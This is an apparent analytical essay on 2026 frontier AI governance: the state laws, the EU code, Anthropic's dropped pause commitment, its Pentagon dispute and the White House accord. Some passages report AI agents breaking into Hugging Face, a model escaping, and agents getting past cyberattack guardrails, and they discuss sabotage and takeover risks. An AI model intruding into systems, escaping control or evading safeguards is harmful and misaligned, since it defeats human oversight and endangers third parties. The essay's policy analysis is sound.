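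### How New York's law came to match California's

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill's broad obligations, which it imposed "without adequate specificity." The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align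 More Closely with California Law*. The amendments removed the audit requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

New York kept some stricter provisions. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that companies must report incidents within 72 hours. A new state office can write further rules, and that power could matter more than the deadline because the office can tighten the details without new legislation.

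OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act while asking for a federal law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that planned to spend millions to keep the act's author, Alex Bores, out of Congress. The donation was Brockman's own, so it is only indirect evidence of OpenAI's position.

Illinois legislators restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which they passed in May 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that SB 315 was the only one of the three state measures to require outside audits. Anthropic supported that bill too.

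### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The code of practice, published a month earlier, sets out one way to meet them. A company that refuses to sign it must show regulators in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires companies to have a framework that covers four risks: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A company must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept and must not release a model that exceeds those limits.

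| | California, SB 53 | New York, final RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Company describes its approach | Same as California | Required, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
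| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Company | Company | Company, but regulators can challenge it |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Mistral's signature is the most informative, because Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so. The code gave it a commercial reason to write one, since it sells its models in Europe. Meta's refusal to sign is limited evidence about its safety work, because Meta had already published its own framework.

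### How labs separated legal duties from voluntary promises

A company can now break the law by failing to follow its own published framework, so it has a reason to choose carefully what it promises there. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy.

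OpenAI made a similar division on May 28, 2026. It designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. The older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that, according to OpenAI (2026), go beyond what the law requires.

The two OpenAI documents differ most on halting development. The legal document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. It does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The legal document also allows but does not require OpenAI to consult outside experts.

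The legal document is broader on one subject, harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, but the document covers manipulation because the European code does. The coverage is thin, since the document sets three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory."

Labs have a good argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. A lab can set harder goals in a voluntary policy than it would if it could be fined for missing them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a lab that secretly ignored its voluntary policy could still be breaking the law. But the lab can openly change that policy, and it has the most reason to change the promises that are hardest to keep.

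### The June 2026 executive order

Federal policy moved from disclosure toward testing in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 giving the government early access to such models. He canceled the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The executive order Trump signed on June 2 asks labs for up to 30 days of access before a public release. An earlier draft asked for 90, but the White House abandoned it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The article does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether they included any safety-focused developers.

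The final order also forbids federal agencies to require a license or advance approval for AI products. Labs can decline to take part. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute liked that it was voluntary but worried about the National Security Agency's power to decide which models qualify. He thought the government could use that power against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

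Amodei welcomed Trump's order as a small step but asked for much more. He thinks disclosure is no longer enough and compares frontier models to airplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, a form of advance approval that the order rules out.

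### Attempts to override the state laws

Trump's administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI separately. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A second attempt that year also failed.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that an earlier draft criticized SB 53 and described the state laws as "fear-based regulatory capture."

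The text of SB 53 gives little support to the charge of regulatory capture, at least in Stigler's sense of established firms using the state to keep out competitors. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of its requirements, so the heaviest duties fall on the large labs accused of capturing it.

An executive order can discourage states from passing AI laws, even though it can't repeal them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the funding threat influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced that law with a narrower one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

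Congress could override the states directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have made the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws national and blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. It would also have required large labs to hire federally licensed outside assessors, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

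In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and how it affects children.

Within those three areas, the bill as introduced would stop states from requiring more than federal law does, much as the federal organic rule stopped certifiers from requiring more. If Congress chose California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, for instance, New York could no longer require them within 72 hours. The bill would also raise standards in most of the country, because it requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does. The drawback would come later, because each stricter provision so far has come from one state adding to another state's law, and states could no longer do that.

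Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption," in which more protective state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which is easy when comparing reporting deadlines but hard when comparing two different kinds of audit.

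No federal law overriding state AI laws had passed by the end of November 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan bills that would require independent testing. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that such bills are unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

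### Whether the law followed the pioneer or the incumbents

SB 53 turned an existing industry practice into a legal duty. Its opening findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a best practice but did not all report enough. Anthropic's early example probably made the law easier to write and harder for other labs to call impractical.

Anthropic shares the credit with others. OpenAI's compliance framework attributes the idea of scaling policies to METR, and advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. SB 1047 had also required safety plans when only a few companies had them, so California might have passed a similar law anyway.

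The final laws suit the incumbents better than the earlier versions did. Before the California and New York measures became law, they lost the provisions that would have forced the leading labs to change most: yearly audits, lawsuits before any harm occurred, and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Anthropic itself had asked for weaker enforcement in 2024. The remaining requirements were close to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing, and OpenAI now says it exceeds them.

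The same law does change what less careful labs must do. A large developer would now break California law if it released a new frontier model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, or published the report weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lab that wants to abandon its framework must also replace it and publicly explain why. In 2024, Anthropic quietly widened its exception for careless rivals. It could not now lawfully make a material change to its compliance framework that quietly.

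So far, the law has raised standards more at lagging labs than at leading ones. Amodei's testing proposal, which he expanded in November 2026, would be a better measure of Anthropic's influence because it would require the leading labs, including his own, to do something they do not already do.

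## The commitments Anthropic dropped and kept in 2026

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped one demanding commitment and refused to drop another. On February 24, it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

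Anthropic had made both commitments voluntarily, and its rivals were free to ignore them. Comparing the two gives some idea of which kinds of restraint a safety-focused developer can maintain under pressure.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic publicly promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

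| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its current level 3 | Make a strong argument that the model does not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Models that help expert teams make weapons far worse than past pandemics | Extend the level 3 safeguards to more kinds of request | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state-backed thieves |
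| Widely trusted models that could sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Models that automate or greatly speed up AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test Claude's behavior | Make strong arguments about states, insiders and the models themselves |

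The biggest change in the table concerns security. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection against model theft on a five-level scale, and the fourth level is meant to stop state-level attackers. Anthropic had treated roughly that standard as a future requirement for itself but now only recommends it to the industry. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April 2, Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Meeting them is only modest evidence that the roadmap works, because launching a project is much easier than getting results from it.

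Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already create the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside review is required only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information.

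The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
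- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise depends on the least careful competitor. If four of five rivals had strong safeguards and the fifth did not, Anthropic would no longer have to match the four. The third covers measures cheap enough that labs have some reason to copy them anyway. Still, Williams and Freund of GovAI think the third promise supports a race to the top, and they encourage other companies to make it too.

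### Changes between April and July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, after readers asked about pausing, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders could not easily show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

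Another April revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and requires Anthropic to get the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. In July the company reduced employees' access to the unredacted reports. All staff with ordinary clearance had been entitled to read them, but Anthropic now only has to show them to 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly redacted version.

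Anthropic also kept adjusting the definition of a highly capable model. Under the July version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI probably doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by nine in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged, does not count. The compulsory outside review and the promises to delay both depend on this threshold, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define.

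### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If one lab stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the labs with the weakest protections determine how fast development proceeds. The careful lab falls behind and loses its ability to do useful safety research or influence policy. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

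Anthropic gave three further reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, Washington had become less interested in regulation, and no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards on its own. RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible."

The argument is strongest when the pause is long. A lab would probably lose its position if it stopped for two years, but might lose little if it stopped for a few weeks. The argument also assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its models and the competition it adds increase it. This is hard to measure, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge it because its business depends on the answer.

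Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on more practical grounds. He thinks protecting a model from the best state-backed thieves could mean halting development for years, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Under the old policy, the company would have had to stop if staff decided a model had crossed such a threshold. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

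A statement Anthropic made two weeks before the rewrite fits this account. On February 10, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold based on automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it had not simply avoided the work.

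Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade governments to act. A lab may be unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. In biology, for example, Claude passes most quick tests of dangerous knowledge, but by the time researchers finish a longer laboratory trial, newer models are available. A company that paused without clear evidence either way might seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks ambitious goals that staff can reach will improve safety more than commitments they regard as hopeless.

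### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics accept that the old policy had become unworkable but still accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it had benefited from. Employees had used the policy to answer skeptics, and in 2023 one wrote that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." Some people who feared advanced AI had treated the policy as a compromise that let Anthropic keep building models because it would stop when it had to. These critics now see little reason to rely on the company's new commitments.

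Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and included an exception for careless rivals, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firmer promise. He is right about the text, but the company had put the promise in its opening summary and the exception in a footnote. Readers could reasonably have thought that the promise was the policy, with an exception for emergencies.

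Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They consider whether Anthropic should have kept the promise and paused, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. The second option would have given the company a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

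They also identify what the public lost. Under the old policy, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors were careless. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. A pause would have signaled to governments that a leading lab considered the danger serious. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but justified a release would attract less attention. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never trigger an alarm.

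Anthropic could have offered more in return. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget or number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or a board vote before the release of very capable models. The company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Amodei's later proposals for compulsory testing partly address that criticism.

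The rewrite diluted the standard by removing the policy's most demanding requirement while keeping its name. Anthropic announced and explained the change, which gave critics a specific decision to object to. Its new reports also include information that the old policy did not require. But more disclosure is a weak substitute for stopping if the danger turns out to be real.

### What other labs did with their own policies

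Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding new reports. The changes since then have been mixed. OpenAI dropped its promise to step aside for a safer competitor, but it kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model and tightened its controls on training. Meta published a fuller framework.

It is hard to attribute any of these changes to Anthropic. OpenAI's stricter controls, for instance, followed break-ins by its own models.

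OpenAI's two pauses provide some evidence about Anthropic's argument. OpenAI stopped important work while Anthropic carried on, yet OpenAI remained a leading lab. A frontier lab can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, but that is weak evidence about the multiyear halt Karnofsky had in mind.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had not objected to military work in general. The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

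In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes," according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. The immediate dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company." The democratic argument for that view is serious, since voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. But a supplier can normally decline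 a contract whose terms it dislikes, and the law may not anticipate everything a new technology makes possible.

On February 27 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. But *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* points out that Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the transition. That is difficult to reconcile with an immediate security threat.

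### What rivals accepted

OpenAI banned all military use until January 2024, when it removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses. It still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people. That December it announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril on systems to counter drones, and in 2025 it won its own Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies in late 2024.

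Within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. Altman said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. But it allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and policy to rule out other uses. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance. OpenAI's stated limits resembled Anthropic's, but it had agreed to allow all lawful uses, a condition Anthropic had refused.

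*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. A lab that discovered a use it opposed would have less power to stop it. Anthropic's refusal did not persuade the government to accept stricter terms from other suppliers, and the government's response gave those suppliers a reason not to ask for such terms.

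### The court rulings and the cost to Anthropic

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the government's ban |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
| August 27 | Lin strikes down the designation under the first law |
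| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the other designation, 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

In April the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The two courts' orders barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

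Judge Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found no meaningful threat to national security and ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

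The appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised a sobering possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, and its history as concerning hostile states. Anthropic had openly insisted on its own terms, which is different from secretly tampering with a system.

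The D.C. Circuit had not yet decided on Anthropic's request for a rehearing on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

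Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock market listing. Anthropic is suing over these losses, so it has reason to emphasize them, but even $2 billion would be ten times the value of its 2025 contract. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to replacements and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

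### Why one commitment gave way and the other held

Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally could also have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the military could turn to a competitor, so refusing might do little to prevent the uses Anthropic feared, and the company would lose influence over how soldiers used AI. Anthropic accepted this kind of reasoning for the pause but rejected it for weapons and surveillance, so the reasoning alone doesn't explain why it dropped one commitment and kept the others.

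The difference in business risk partly explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but kept refusing two uses. A long pause would have affected every product and customer, and might have ended Anthropic's time as a frontier lab, while refusing the two uses initially put one customer at risk. But the potential losses rose sharply once the government blacklisted the company, and Anthropic still did not back down. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have settled.

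The military limits were also much clearer than the commitment to pause. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove two named restrictions, and anyone could see whether it had agreed. A pause was required only if Anthropic judged that a model had crossed a threshold, and the company considered its tests for this inconclusive. Anthropic could have continued developing models for a long time without clearly violating the old policy.

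Publicity probably reinforced this difference. Anthropic chose when to revise its scaling policy and published its reasons at the same time. In the Pentagon dispute, the president and the defense secretary attacked the company by name, so giving way would have looked like surrender. It would also have undermined Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals, a claim that helps it win customers and recruit staff.

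The evidence about staff is weaker. Anthropic's employees had been able to discuss drafts of the new scaling policy for months, and some thought it an improvement. They could justify dropping the pause to themselves as better for safety, which would have been harder to do with lifting a ban on mass surveillance. The protests and resignations at Google over its own Pentagon deal suggest that Anthropic might have faced something similar if it had agreed to lift the ban.

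The comparison is limited because the Pentagon tested Anthropic's military restrictions, whereas the company withdrew the pause commitment before it had to decide whether to pause work on a model. Karnofsky's account makes it unlikely that Anthropic would have kept that promise, since he did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

### Who will control Anthropic as a public company

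On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Ordinary shareholders will have almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share owned by a separate company.

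The founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, however little of Anthropic they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. A founder with 2 percent of the company would keep 0.4 percent, but the group's voting power would not change. That power ends only if the holding company has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

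This strongly protects Anthropic against an investor who wants to replace the board or sell the company. It protects Anthropic's purpose less well, because it relies on the founders and trustees to keep caring about that purpose, and ordinary shareholders could not easily remove founders who abandoned it. The board must consult the trust about changes to the scaling policy but does not need its consent, although a trust that chooses most directors could eventually replace a board it distrusted.

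Shareholders can also influence a company without voting. If they sell, the share price falls, so raising money for computing becomes more expensive and employees' stock loses value. OpenAI's board had full legal authority in 2023 but still lost when the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders would be harder to remove than OpenAI's directors were, but they would need money and talent just as much.

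Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight months before it filed to go public, so public shareholders could not have forced the change. It cited competition from other labs, which no arrangement of voting shares can remove.

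## The White House accord of 2026 and evaluators working inside the labs

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, partly because it thought a lab that paused alone would achieve little. If it was right, cautious labs need an arrangement that slows all of them together. People at the leading labs spent much of the rest of the year asking for one. In September, six companies signed a White House agreement on safety, but it did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

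### The employees' letter

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to explicitly call for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

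OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of several labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The statement had 1,324 signatories by August 2, and Willison (2026) noted that Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had also signed.

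The signatories wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. A lab that slows down needs some way to check that its rivals are slowing down too. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later but did not want one now.

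OpenAI backed the letter as a company. It said in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace.

The letter shows that concern about speed had spread well beyond Anthropic, including to Meta, which was not founded to make AI safe. It is weak evidence that anyone changed their conduct, because the signatories gave up little and committed to nothing. Meanwhile, the government was already holding back particular models. According to Nolan, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

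### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

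Amodei thought that earlier proposals for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

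1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic took alone was letting in evaluators, which need not slow its development of models. A lab that does this gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it could lose customers if it developed models more slowly.

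According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's essay. OpenAI paused some of its training later that month, but only after another of its models had escaped, so the pause does not show that Amodei had persuaded the company.

Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company was beating OpenAI commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that competition could lead to a race to the bottom but doubted that the industry should police itself.

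The Trump administration was less sympathetic. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told the labs to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, also quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as saying that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks thought the alarm was a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn attention to the issue, was "orchestrated."

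Sacks was right that a lab could slow down without a new law. Amodei's case for a common rule depends on how much good one lab's slowdown would do if the others carried on.

### What the six companies signed

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

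1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
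4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's passage about models getting into other systems closely matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that year. The rest mostly concerns governance, where Stelling and colleagues had found company frameworks especially weak, including on internal audit. Parts of the accord would therefore probably require some signatories to do something new.

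But the companies already followed several of the accord's practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The leading labs had guardrails against cyberattacks by their own models, for example, and OpenAI's agents had gotten past them.

The accord has no penalties, deadlines or limits on how fast labs develop AI. Without a deadline, a company that has not appointed an auditor can always say it is still working on it. After the 2024 Seoul summit, by contrast, companies had nine months to publish safety frameworks, so observers could easily list those that missed the deadline. The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may hesitate to criticize it, as organic certifiers may hesitate to criticize the farms that pay them.

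Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start," according to Basu. Sacks presented it as a success in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The text gives both sides some support. The signatories state that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Sacks and Johnson's position. They also write that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, which leaves room for what Amodei wanted. Sacks's reading fits better with what the companies agreed to do. But making each company responsible for its own models does not settle how fast they should all develop AI, because a careful company's customers can still switch to a faster one.

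Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. If his essay, published 17 days before the accord, did influence the text, the accord adopted a much weaker version of his idea. He had asked for assessors with continuous, staff-like access, but a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits once a year. The accord also omitted his proposed limits on the rate of progress.

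### A model of three racing labs

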